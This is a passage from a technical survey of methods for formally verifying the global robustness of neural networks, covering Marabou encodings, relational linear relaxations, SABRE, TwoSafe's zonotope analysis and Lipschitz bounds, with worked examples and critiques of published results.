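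Marabou receives both copies of the network and runs a separate query for each class i. A solution to the query is a pair of nearby inputs x and y such that the network assigns x to class i with confidence above τ and assigns y to another class. If no query has a solution, the property holds. Otherwise, Marabou returns such a pair. The binary search repeats these queries with different values of τ to find the lowest provable τ to the nearest 0.05.

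Softmax confidence is an obstacle because it contains exponentials, which Marabou cannot handle. Athavale and colleagues replace it in two steps. Let s be the winning class's margin over the next highest score, and let Sig(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With n classes, the true confidence lies between two values that depend only on s and n:

Sig(s − ln(n − 1)) ≤ confidence ≤ Sig(s)

The upper value is exact when all other classes except the runner-up have negligible scores, and the lower value is exact when all the other classes tie. The method uses the lower value. The published formula adds ln(n − 1), but the derivation and the error bound both require subtracting it. The remaining function, Sig, is not linear, so the method replaces it with 35 straight segments that stay within 0.005 of it. Marabou has no if-then construct for choosing the right segment, so the method combines the segments with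 minima and maxima.

### What the soundness theorem covers

The approximate confidence can be lower than the true one by at most

b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2 × (error of the straight segments)

The soundness theorem states that if the approximate network satisfies the property at threshold τ − b, the real network satisfies it at τ. It applies only to inputs x whose approximate confidence is above 0.5. To cover every input with confidence above τ, τ − b must therefore be at least 0.5. Leaving out the 0.01 from the straight segments, this gives:

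| Classes | b | Lowest τ fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

No prediction has a confidence above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a classifier that distinguishes ten digits. Athavale and colleagues limit the method to networks with two to five outputs.

The published proof also has a gap. It relies on the approximate and the real network agreeing on the class of both x and y, but an earlier theorem guarantees this only when the approximate confidence is above 0.5, and the property allows y to have a lower confidence. The gap looks repairable. Only the class with the highest score has a positive margin over all the others, so any strictly increasing approximation of Sig also gives that class the highest approximate confidence.

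For a fixed threshold τ, the softmax approximation may be unnecessary. Marabou can handle a condition on the margin exactly, so it could check all inputs with a margin above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which include every input with confidence above τ. This check is sound for any number of classes and can be less demanding than the approximation. For three classes and τ = 0.9, it covers inputs with a margin above 2.20, while the approximation at the lowered threshold covers every input with a margin above about 1.68. With more than two classes, however, a network might fail the check because of inputs that the property exempts.

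### Counterexamples and empty proofs

Marabou is complete for the constraints it accepts, so any false alarm comes from the approximation of softmax. With two classes, Athavale's method is complete for the asymmetric property except for thresholds within about 0.01 of the true limit. With three or more classes, it is incomplete and can leave some thresholds undecided.

This happened with a three-class network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers used the same method to check fairness, which here means that changing a defendant's ethnicity does not change a confident prediction. They proved the property for confidence above 0.999. Below that, Marabou returned a counterexample, and running the real network on it gave a confidence of 0.969. The network is unfair at any threshold below 0.969, and the range from 0.969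 to 0.999 remains undecided.

A correct proof can also give very little information about a network. For a two-class network trained on German credit records, Athavale and colleagues found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7. They report that the network is robust for all input distances once the confidence is at least 0.75. If the distance can span the whole domain, an input with confidence above 0.75 must have the same class as every other input. But the counterexamples show that the network predicts both classes. Taken literally, the result means that this network's confidence never exceeds 0.75, so the proof protects no predictions. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that networks with low confidence can pass in this way. A simple safeguard is to have the solver search for one input of each class with confidence above τ before the main check.

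## Bounding the difference between two runs with linear constraints

An exact solver may have to check every combination of on and off neurons in both copies of the network. A verifier can avoid this search by replacing each ReLU with a few linear constraints. The resulting linear program has no binary variables, so it is much easier to solve than a MILP. However, the constraints over-approximate the network, so the result is only an upper bound on the change in the output. The gap between this bound and the true change depends mostly on whether the constraints describe the values in each run or the difference between the two runs.

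### Why separate bounds fail

A verifier that uses only the small network's output range computes the same bound of 2 as in the first section, whether ε is 0.1 or 0.001.

Linking the inputs of the two copies helps less than one might expect. The usual linear approximation of a single ReLU, whose input ẑ lies between a negative l and a positive u, is

z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

For the second neuron, l = −1 and u = 1, so when ẑ is 0, the constraints allow any output from 0 to 0.5. With the inputs (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), the second neuron's input is 0 in both runs, but the constraints allow it to output 0.5 in one run and 0 in the other. The first neuron's true output changes by 0.2, so the total change is 0.7, the most these constraints permit. For other small values of ε, the bound is 0.5 + 2ε, which stays above 0.5 however close the inputs are.

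Wang and colleagues show the same effect in another two-input network, where the true change is at most 0.2. Bounding the hidden neurons of each copy separately gave 1.5, or 7.5 times the true maximum. They report that relaxing the ReLUs of each copy separately gave a range 10.9 times too wide. That figure looks too high, because the same relaxation limits each output to between 0 and 1.44. The difference therefore cannot exceed 1.44, which is 7.2 times the true maximum and, like 1.5, too loose for a safety argument.

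*Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh) describes two earlier verifiers with these weaknesses. One treats all runs as independent. The other links them only at the input layer, which, according to the paper, brings limited improvement.

### Difference variables

A difference variable is the value of a neuron in one run minus its value in the other. Fukuda and colleagues call it a relational neuron. Each ReLU has one such variable for its input and one for its output. If p is the ReLU's input in the run on x and q its input in the run on y, these are

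Δin = p − q

Δout = ReLU(p) − ReLU(q)

Weighted sums are easy to handle. Subtracting one copy's sum from the other's cancels the biases, which are the same in both, and leaves the weights applied to the difference between the two inputs.

For a ReLU, the output difference Δout always lies between 0 and the input difference Δin. If Δin ≥ 0, then Δout ≥ 0 because a ReLU never decreases as its input rises, and Δout ≤ Δin because its output never rises faster than its input. If Δin is negative, swapping the runs gives Δin ≤ Δout ≤ 0. Δout equals Δin if the neuron is on in both runs, 0 if it is off in both, and a value in between if it is on in only one.

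On a plot of Δout against Δin, the possible pairs fill two triangles that touch at the origin, like a bow tie. A linear program cannot represent this shape exactly, because linear constraints always describe a convex region, one without dents. The verifier uses the smallest convex region that contains both triangles. If Δin lies between a negative l and a positive u, its lower and upper edges are

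Δout ≥ l(u − Δin)/(u − l)

Δout ≤ u(Δin − l)/(u − l)

The approximation is loosest at Δin = 0. The ReLU's input is then the same in both runs, so its output must be the same too, but the constraints allow any Δout from ul/(u − l) to −ul/(u − l).

### Three bounds for the small network

Let Δ₁ = x₁ − y₁ and Δ₂ = x₂ − y₂. For ε = 0.1, both lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The input differences of the two neurons are Δ₁ + Δ₂ and Δ₁ − Δ₂, so each lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

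The quickest method keeps only these ranges. Each neuron's output can then change by at most 0.2, so the network's output can change by at most 0.4. This bound is tighter than 0.7, but it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. Δ₁ + Δ₂ reaches 0.2 only when both inputs rise by 0.1, and then Δ₁ − Δ₂ is 0.

The linear constraints take this into account. The first neuron is on in both runs, so its output difference is exactly Δ₁ + Δ₂. For the second neuron, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so its output difference is at most 0.5(Δ₁ − Δ₂) + 0.1. Adding the two gives

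f(x) − f(y) ≤ 1.5Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0.3

To remove the remaining error, we can split on the sign of the second neuron's input difference:

- If Δ₁ − Δ₂ ≥ 0, the second neuron adds at most Δ₁ − Δ₂. The total is at most 2Δ₁, or 0.2.
- If Δ₁ − Δ₂ ≤ 0, the second neuron adds at most 0. The total is at most Δ₁ + Δ₂, or 0.2.

This is the exact answer. The table compares the methods at two values of ε.

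| What the verifier tracks | Bound for ε = 0.1 | Bound for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Output range of each run | 2 | 2 |
| Linked inputs, each ReLU relaxed separately | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Ranges of the difference variables | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Linear constraints on the differences | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| The same constraints after one split | 0.2 | 0.02 |

### The interleaved twin encoding

The basic two-copy encoding connects the copies only at their inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues interleave them by adding difference variables at every hidden neuron, before and after the ReLU. Their constraints describe the ReLUs of one copy and the differences between the copies, and adding the differences to the first copy's values gives the second copy's values. The extra variables are useful when the verifier approximates, but an exact solver does not need them because the two copies already determine them.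 This encoding produced the bound on the distance estimate in the cruise control study.

To keep each optimisation problem small, the method cuts the network into overlapping pieces, one for each neuron. Each piece contains the neuron and a few layers before it (two in the smaller test networks and three in the larger ones). The method uses the known ranges of every value and difference at the start of the piece to solve for the ranges of the neuron's own value and difference. These then serve as starting ranges for later pieces. The number of problems grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

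Each cut loses information about which combinations of values can occur together. If we cut the small network after its hidden layer, the last piece only has the range from −0.2 to 0.2 for each hidden difference, and the bound goes back to 0.4. In Wang's example, where the true change is 0.2, cutting the network gives 0.3, and relaxing the whole network without cuts gives 0.275. The constraints limit the input difference of the last ReLU to 0.25, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so 0.25 would be a valid, tighter bound. The method gives 0.275 because it uses the wider range ±0.3 in the linear formula.

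The method can also encode some ReLUs exactly with binary variables, as in a MILP. It scores each neuron by the largest gap between its lower and upper linear bounds and keeps the highest-scoring neurons exact. The gap is −ul/(u − l) for a ReLU in a single run, and the larger of |l| and |u| for a difference. Wang and colleagues kept half the neurons exact in the small networks they tested and 30 per layer in the larger ones. On four networks for which they also had the exact answer, the bounds were about 13% to 40% too high.

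This score measures how loose the constraints on a neuron are, but not how much the neuron affects the output. A neuron with a wide gap and outgoing weights close to zero could therefore use up a binary variable without improving the result.

### Working backwards without a solver

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training*, replaced the optimisation solver with direct calculation. Their tool, GROCET, starts from the output difference and works backwards. At each ReLU it substitutes one of the two linear bounds, until only the input differences remain. For the small network at ε = 0.1, the result is

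f(x) − f(y) ≤ Δ₁ + 0.2 ≤ 0.3

The largest value of such an expression is its constant plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, so the last step needs no solver either. The rest is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. The published ReLU formulas swap the lower and upper bounds, so anyone reimplementing the method should check them.

GROCET's constraints hold for any value of a neuron's input, so its bound depends on neither the biases nor the domain. For the small network, the bound before any split is 3ε on every domain. The result is very general, but GROCET cannot use a neuron's stability to tighten it. GROCET can also split on the sign of a difference variable. Splitting on the second neuron's difference alone leaves the bound at 0.3, because GROCET still allows for the first neuron being off. The bound falls to 0.2 only after splitting on the first neuron's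 difference as well.

The backward calculation also gives gradients, so developers can add the bound to the training loss as a penalty on sensitivity. Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The certified output change was more than ten times smaller than with ordinary training, but test accuracy fell.

### What RaVeN takes from the individual runs

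RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, uses the same two linear bounds but tightens them with the ranges of the individual runs. Fukuda and colleagues set out its rules, which depend on whether the neuron is always on, always off or unstable in each run. The main cases are:

| Neuron in the run on x | Neuron in the run on y | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Exactly Δin |
| Off | Off | 0 |
| On | Off | Exactly p |
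| Off | On | Exactly −q |
| Unstable | Off | Within the ordinary linear bounds on ReLU(p) |
| Unstable | Unstable | Within the bounds from the separate runs and from Δin |

For global robustness, both runs have the same domain and start with the same ranges, so a neuron can be always on in one run and always off in the other only after a split. At the start, the most useful rule is the one for neurons that are on in both runs. It makes the first neuron of the small network exact, so one split was enough to reach 0.2 above.

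This precision requires more computation. Suresh and colleagues point out that tracking linear relationships across all runs at every layer can be computationally demanding. They describe a successor, RACoon, that is as precise as RaVeN but uses gradient descent to find its bounds faster.

### SABRE's search

RaVeN computes its bounds only once, so the true difference may be within δ even when the bound is above it. SABRE, the tool of Fukuda and colleagues, continues from there with branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases until the bound on each case is tight enough to decide it.

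For every case, SABRE uses linear programs to find the smallest and largest possible output difference. Their constraints cover:

- the domain of both inputs and the limit ε on the difference between them;
- the weighted sums in each run, and the same sums for the differences;
- the ordinary linear bounds on each ReLU in each run;
- the linear bounds on each ReLU's output difference, including RaVeN's rules;
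- the signs that earlier splits have fixed.

The search keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute its bounds. If the output difference stays between −δ and δ, the case needs no further work.
2. Otherwise, take the pair of inputs from the linear program's solution and run the real network on both. If the outputs differ by more than δ, stop and return this pair as a counterexample.
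3. If they do not, the pair was a false alarm. Choose a difference variable and add two cases to the list, one in which it is at most 0 and one in which it is at least 0.

An empty list means that SABRE has proved the property.

Suppose we want to show that the small network's output changes by at most 0.25 for ε = 0.1. The first linear program gives a bound of 0.3, reached for example with the inputs (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5). The network's actual outputs for these inputs are 1.2 and 1.0, which differ by 0.2, so the pair is not a real counterexample. When we split on the second neuron's difference, neither case allows a change of more than 0.2, which proves the 0.25 bound.

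### Choosing the next split

A network with thousands of neurons has thousands of possible splits, and solving new linear programs for each would take too long, so SABRE estimates the benefit of each split from the dual problem. Every linear program has a dual, a second optimisation problem whose solutions give bounds on the first. Fukuda and colleagues derive a dual solution with one backward pass through the network. The value of this solution is a sum with separate terms for the inputs, the biases and the approximation at each neuron.

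Such a sum helps in choosing which neuron to split. In the small network, the input differences contribute 0.2 to the bound of 0.3, and the approximation at the second neuron contributes the other 0.1. The first neuron has no approximation error to remove, so the split should be on the second.

SABRE generally scores a neuron by how much a split would change its own bias and approximation terms. The bounding step has already produced the numbers needed, so each score takes constant time. Unlike the gap that Wang and colleagues use, the score also reflects how strongly a neuron's error affects the output. It is an estimate because it leaves out changes in the input terms. A bad choice of neuron slows the search but cannot make a proof wrong. On all five benchmarks in Fukuda's experiments, SABRE solved more problems with this score than with random choices.

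### Why SABRE is incomplete

A complete verifier can remove all approximation by splitting on whether each unstable ReLU is on or off. Splitting on the sign of a difference still leaves some approximation. If Δin is positive, the constraints allow Δout to be anything between 0 and Δin, even though its true value depends on where the neuron's inputs in the two runs lie relative to zero.

A network with a single input t between −1 and 1 shows the consequence:

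output = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t)

This equals t, so for ε = 0.1 the output changes by at most 0.1. If t is 0.1 higher in one run than in the other, the constraints allow the first ReLU to rise by 0.1 while the second falls by 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.2. Both differences already have a fixed sign, so splitting on them further cannot help. SABRE could therefore never prove this network robust for δ = 0.15, although the property is true. Splitting on whether t is positive in each run would prove it.

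Fukuda and colleagues accept this limitation because hard problems usually have more difference variables than the search can split on within the time limit. They leave combining the two kinds of split for future work, since a verifier would need a rule for when to switch between them.

### Splitting on differences or on individual neurons

RABBit, a tool by Suresh and colleagues, had already applied branch and bound to properties that involve several runs, but it splits on individual neurons. It handles universal perturbations, where an attacker applies the same change to several images. Suresh and colleagues note that splitting all runs together leaves fewer cases per run. With two runs and 100 sub-problems, each run gets about 10 cases, compared with 50 if the verifier splits each run independently. Independent splitting makes less use of the relationship between the runs, so RABBit combines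 both approaches.

Fukuda and colleagues argue that a verifier for global robustness should split on the differences between the two runs, because the property limits a difference. Splitting on an individual neuron settles its state in one run but not in the other. In the small network, splitting on the second neuron in the run on x lowers the upper limit on f(x) − f(y) to 0.2 but leaves the lower limit at −0.3. A single split on the difference gives limits of −0.2 and 0.2.

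This advantage partly disappears if the verifier uses symmetry. Swapping x and y turns an upper limit of 0.2 over all pairs into a lower limit of −0.2, as in the exact encoding. Either kind of split then gives the exact answer in the small network.

The same symmetry casts doubt on the example that Fukuda and colleagues use to motivate their method. For a tiny network, they report the interval [−0.15, 0.15] from an individual split and the tighter interval [−0.067, 0.15] from a split on a difference. Their definition of global robustness makes the range over all pairs symmetric, so the second interval probably describes only one of the difference split's two cases. The other case would then give [−0.15, 0.067], and together they would span the same range as the individual split.

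The experiments are better evidence, since SABRE solved more problems on four of the five benchmarks than two variants that split on individual neurons, one of which chose its splits using the same dual problem as SABRE. Fukuda and colleagues neither cite GROCET nor compare SABRE with it, although GROCET had split on the signs of differences four years earlier. GROCET's developers did not explain this choice but said they would later.

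The exception was CIFAR-10, where individual splits did clearly better at ε = 1/256, the two kinds performed about equally at 2/256, and splits on differences did better at 3/256. Fukuda and colleagues explain that the difference ranges start at ±ε and pass through every layer, so when ε is small, the ranges are narrow and splitting them removes little approximation error. They add that the CIFAR-10 network has many more unstable neurons than the other image networks of similar structure, so each split on a difference improves the bound only slightly.

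The first part of this explanation is plausible, but the tests do not isolate the effect of ε. Their domain is a box around one image that extends two to four times ε in each direction, so it shrank along with ε. A smaller domain also reduces the approximation error of individual ReLUs, which should make individual splits less useful too.

The point about unstable neurons also fits poorly with another of their experiments. As they perturbed more input dimensions, the average number of unstable neurons rose from about 17 to about 406 out of 2,068, yet splits on differences still performed better. Varying ε with the network and domain fixed would show more clearly when each kind of split works better.

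## Zonotope analysis of confident predictions

SABRE bounds the change in a numerical output and solves linear programs for every case it examines. TwoSafe, a tool that Athavale and colleagues presented in 2026, instead checks the confidence-based definitions for classifiers. Like SABRE, it tracks the difference between two runs. However, it carries this difference through the network with zonotopes, which need only matrix arithmetic, and solves linear programs only at the output.

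### Passing a set through a layer

A zonotope is a set made of a centre plus weighted directions. Each of these free weights, which have nothing to do with the network's own weights, can take any value from −1 to 1. The unit square of inputs to the small network is the zonotope

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁

x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂

The linear part of a layer maps a zonotope exactly. The tool multiplies the centre and the directions by the weight matrix and adds the biases to the centre. For the two hidden neurons this gives

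x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂

x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

The range of such an expression is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients, so the first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1. Both expressions contain the same e₁ and e₂, which preserves the dependence between the two neurons.

A stable ReLU either keeps its expression or replaces it with 0. An unstable ReLU is not linear, so the tool encloses it in a band between two parallel lines and adds one new direction to cover the height of the band. TwoSafe takes this rule from DeepZ, a local verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced. If the neuron's input lies between l and u, the narrowest band has slope u/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, the ReLU's output lies between half its input and half its input plus 0.5, so

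z₂ = 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through the same interval and also gets a centre of 0.25. Adding the first neuron gives an output of 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies between 0 and 2.5, while the true range is 0 to 2.

In their version of this example, Athavale and colleagues get a range of 0 to 3 because they write 0.5 + 0.5e₃ where the standard rule needs only 0.25 + 0.25e₃. Their result is sound, but the band is twice as high as necessary, and the range is no better than bounding each neuron separately would give. With the narrower band, the zonotope is just tight enough to prove the claim from the first section that the output never exceeds 2.5.

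### Comparing two networks on the same input

TwoSafe builds on VeryDiff, a tool that Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, designed to check whether two networks, such as an original and its compressed version, behave alike on the same input. VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers side by side: one for each network's values and a differential zonotope for the difference between them. If the networks have weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, the linear part of a layer changes the difference to

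W₁ × (old difference) + (W₁ − W₂) × (values in the second network) + (b₁ − b₂)

For two copies of one network, only the first term remains.

The separate differential zonotope matters because the error terms of the two runs do not cancel when we subtract the outputs. Suppose we compare the small network with itself on the same input. Each run has its own free weight for the error at the second neuron, so the subtraction allows a difference of up to 0.5, or 1 with the wider band. The differential zonotope starts at 0 and stays there, which proves that the outputs are equal.

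VeryDiff distinguishes nine combinations at a ReLU, since the neuron can be always on, always off or unstable in each run. Six combinations need no new direction in the differential zonotope. The other three, in which the neuron is unstable in at least one run and always off in neither, add one. If the neuron is unstable in both runs, VeryDiff puts a band around the output difference that resembles the linear constraints of the previous section, except that a zonotope's upper and lower edges must be parallel. The band matches those constraints when the input difference has a range symmetric around zero, as it does in a robustness check before any split, and is looser otherwise.

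### Why robustness needs another starting set

VeryDiff starts with equal inputs and a difference of zero, but a robustness check compares two different inputs to one network. The starting set must therefore contain every allowed pair and preferably no others. Athavale and colleagues describe several obvious candidates that fail. The table shows these candidates for a single input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, where p, q, d, s and t are free weights.

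| Starting set | x | y | x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.1d |
| Separate weights, subtracted | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5q | 0.5p − 0.5q |
| Separate weights and separate difference | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5q | 0.1d |
| Extra weight in one run | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.1d | −0.1d |
| Halo | 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05s | 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05t | 0.05s − 0.05t |

The shared weight is unsound because it makes x and y equal. The analysis therefore misses every pair that differs, such as x = 0 and y = 0.1.

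With separate weights and plain subtraction, the difference ranges from −1 to 1, ten times the limit of 0.1. A linear program could restore the limit at the output, but the loose difference would already have made the bounds at every ReLU too wide.

Giving the difference its own weight fixes its range but disconnects it from x and y, so a ReLU rule that combines them can produce a range containing values that no valid input reaches. If a neuron is unstable in one run and always on in the other, the rule subtracts a multiple of x from the difference. For a multiple of 0.5, the result ranges from −0.6 to 0.1. Reaching 0.1 would require x = 0 and y = −0.1, which is outside the domain. Both runs have the same ranges before any split, so this combination of neuron states only arises after one.

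Using an extra weight in one run is sound, but y then ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier might reject a robust network because of an input that can never occur. Shrinking the shared part from 0.5 to 0.4 keeps y in the domain but limits x to values between 0.1 and 0.9, which is unsound again.

### The halo

The last row of the table shows the differential halo zonotope. Both inputs share a centre, 0.5 + 0.45p, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. Each input can differ from this centre by up to 0.05, independently of the other. The name refers to the ring of reachable points around each centre.

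The pair x = 0 and y = 0.1 lies on the edge of the allowed set. To reach x = 0, both p and s must be −1. The centre is then 0.05, and t = 1 gives y = 0.1. Reaching y = 0.11 would require t = 1.2, which is not allowed, so the halo excludes the pair x = 0 and y = 0.11.

The same reasoning shows that the halo covers exactly the allowed pairs. Two inputs within 0.05 of the same permitted centre both lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Conversely, if two inputs in the domain differ by at most 0.1, their midpoint is within 0.05 of both and can serve as the centre. If the midpoint is below 0.05 or above 0.95, the nearest permitted centre works instead.

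The zonotope analysis also stays precise in the ReLU rule that caused problems above. Subtracting 0.5x from the difference now gives a range of −0.55 to 0.05, and allowed pairs can reach both ends.

A network with several inputs gets one halo per input, each with three free weights, so the analysis of the activity-recognition network, which has 561 inputs, starts with 1,683 directions. The user can set a different ε for each input. In the small network at ε = 0.1, subtracting the two output zonotopes bounds the change in the output by 0.7, while the differential zonotope bounds it by 0.3. Linear constraints gave the same bounds in the previous section, but the zonotope analysis did not need a solver.

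### How confidence enters the check

At the output, TwoSafe has to rule out that x belongs confidently to class j while y belongs to another class k. For each ordered pair of classes it sets up a linear program whose variables are the free weights, with these constraints:

score_j(x) ≥ score_i(x) + ln(τ₁/(1 − τ₁)) for every class i other than j

score_k(y) ≥ score_i(y) + ln(τ₂/(1 − τ₂)) for every class i other than k

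scores(x) − scores(y) = the value of the differential zonotope

If no choice of free weights satisfies the constraints for any pair of classes, the property holds for the whole set. Setting τ₂ = τ₁ checks the symmetric definition, and setting τ₂ = 0.5 checks the asymmetric one. When τ₂ = 0.5, ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so y only has to belong to class k.

The small classifier with the classes "high" and "low" shows what the differential zonotope contributes. Because "low" has a fixed score, the output has to fall by at least the sum of the two required margins for x to be "high" and y "low". The verifier succeeds once that sum exceeds its bound on the fall. Before any split, this gives the following limits for ε = 0.1:

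| Bound on the fall in output | Symmetric: proof for τ above | Asymmetric: proof for τ above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (two runs subtracted) | 0.587 | 0.668 |
| 0.3 (differential zonotope) | 0.537 | 0.574 |
| 0.2 (exact) | 0.525 | 0.550 |

This classifier's confidence never exceeds 0.731, so the improvement from 0.668 to 0.574 extends the guarantee to a large share of its possible confidence values.

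Without a confidence requirement, the differential zonotope would be useless here, because the required fall would be zero and a bound of 0.3 cannot rule that out. Teuber and colleagues found the same problem when they compared two networks. Differential zonotopes let VeryDiff prove 1,430% more cases on one set of MNIST benchmarks that limited the difference in outputs, but slowed it down when the property was that both networks predict the same class. Teuber and colleagues argue that this is a limit of differential verification generally, and they added a confidence threshold to their property to avoid it.

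The constraint on the margin replaces the 35-segment approximation of softmax in the Marabou-based method that Athavale and colleagues published in 2024. With more than two classes, it also admits some inputs with confidence below τ. The lowest confidence it admits, when all the other classes tie, is:

| Classes | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

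The excess shrinks as τ approaches 1, whereas the older method's error allowance is the same at every threshold. TwoSafe can therefore give guarantees for a ten-class network, something the older soundness theorem could not do.

To save time, TwoSafe records which pairs of classes it has already ruled out. It also first solves a smaller linear program that omits the condition on y's confidence and checks only whether class j can lose its lead in the second run. It solves the full program only if class j can.

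### Splitting without losing pairs

When the check is inconclusive, TwoSafe divides the set into two and analyses each part separately. Cutting the domain in half for both runs would be unsound. For example, if we cut the unit square at x₁ = 0.5, the inputs (0.55, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.2) fall into different halves, so the analysis never compares them, although one is "high" and the other "low".

TwoSafe instead splits the range of a free weight. Splitting p at 0 divides the shared centres into those from 0.05 to 0.5 and those from 0.5 to 0.95. Inputs in the two parts range from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1. The parts overlap by ε, so every allowed pair lies in at least one of them. The pair above is centred at 0.5 in the first coordinate, so it appears in both.

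The tool can also split s or t. A split on p narrows the range of both runs, which can make unstable neurons stable. A split on s or t narrows the range of the difference between the runs. After splitting both s and t at 0, the sign of the difference is known in two of the four parts, and in the other two the difference lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

A heuristic estimates how strongly each free weight influences the output and splits the most influential one. Athavale and colleagues adapted it from VeryDiff. They had to rescale the estimates because the coefficients of p are usually much larger than those of s and t (here 0.45 against 0.05), and the original version often produced values above 10 million.

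### Counterexamples and "unknown"

Like SABRE, TwoSafe keeps a list of open parts, which at first holds only the full halo zonotope. It removes each part that passes the check at the output and returns "safe" when the list is empty.

If a linear program has a solution, the values of the free weights determine a specific pair of inputs. TwoSafe runs the real network on both inputs and returns "unsafe" if the pair violates the property. Otherwise it splits the part. The linear program maximises the score of class k in the second run to make a real violation more likely.

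TwoSafe has no separate search for counterexamples, such as VHAGaR's attack, and Athavale and colleagues name adding one as future work. The lack of one is probably a weakness, since Teuber and colleagues report that VeryDiff, which uses a similar approach to TwoSafe, found fewer counterexamples on a set of MNIST benchmarks than α,β-CROWN, a general verifier with built-in attacks.

If time runs out while parts are still open, the answer is "unknown", which is no evidence for or against robustness. More time usually helps because smaller parts have smaller approximation errors, but the search isn't guaranteed to finish, and with several classes it may be unable to. Suppose a five-class network satisfies the property at τ = 0.9, but one input with a confidence of 0.7 has a margin above ln 9 and changes class under a small disturbance. The linear program includes this input even though the property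 exempts it. TwoSafe would keep finding the input and its disturbed version, rejecting them as a counterexample and splitting again until the time limit.

TwoSafe tests the centres of its zonotopes for an input with confidence above the threshold, because a proof holds trivially if no such input exists. Athavale and colleagues found such an input for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, so it is unknown whether their ACAS Xu proofs cover any predictions.

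### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument, for two results:

- The halo for one input contains exactly the pairs that lie in the domain and differ by at most ε.
- Splitting a free weight loses no pair.

These choices are sensible because an encoding can easily lose pairs unnoticed, as the failed starting sets show. The rest of the soundness argument consists of ordinary written proofs for the linear programs and the main theorem, which states that "safe" implies the chosen robustness property and "unsafe" comes with a real counterexample. The argument also relies on the written proofs for VeryDiff's layer rules. VeryDiff's main theorem concerns two networks on the same input, but the layer rules also hold for different inputs, so TwoSafe can use them.

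Isabelle did not check the program itself, which Athavale and colleagues wrote in Julia and which calls the commercial solver Gurobi. A programming error or a wrong answer from the solver could therefore still produce a false "safe". Rounding could also cause errors, since the two Isabelle results concern exact real numbers and the program calculates with limited precision.

Other zonotope tools provide stronger assurance. Singh and colleagues designed DeepZ to be sound under floating-point arithmetic. *Tool Presentation* (2015) goes further with a zonotope-based tool for systems that change continuously over time. Isabelle verifies the tool's algorithm, including its treatment of rounding errors.

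## Lipschitz bounds and sampling as cheaper checks

SABRE and TwoSafe may have to split a problem many times, and either can run out of time without an answer. A Lipschitz constant K avoids this search. It limits the output change to K times the input change, which proves the output-difference property with δ = Kε for every ε at once. Computing the smallest K is NP-hard, and the exact methods that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists, such as MILP and branch and bound, take exponential time. An upper bound on K takes much less computation and still gives a true guarantee.

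### Multiplying the norms of the layers

The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between two inputs. Since biases cancel and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, the product of the layers' norms is a valid K.

If we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the small network, the rows of the first layer are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The output layer has one row, (1, 1), so its norm is also 2. Multiplying the norms gives K = 4 and a bound of 0.4 for ε = 0.1, twice the true value of 0.2. The ranges of the difference variables also gave 0.4, for the same reason.

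The error tends to grow with depth because the product is calculated as if every layer stretched the difference as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles its first neuron and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Both layers have norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every positive input unchanged. Five such pairs give a bound of 1,024 for a network whose true constant is 1.

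For one randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, computed a product of about 3 × 10¹⁰. The network's actual slope at the input they examined was 0.0015. The network may be steeper elsewhere, so the ratio of these two numbers may overstate how loose the product is. Still, a K of 3 × 10¹⁰ allows the output to change by 30,000 when the input changes by a millionth, which is too much for a useful guarantee.

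Much of this literature instead measures Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Each layer of the small network then has norm √2, and the product is 2, which is exact for this distance. But if both inputs can change by 0.1, the Euclidean distance can reach 0.141, so the bound on the output change is 0.28. Converting a limit on each input to a Euclidean distance multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. A good Euclidean bound may therefore be too loose to be useful for small changes to every pixel.

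### Semidefinite bounds

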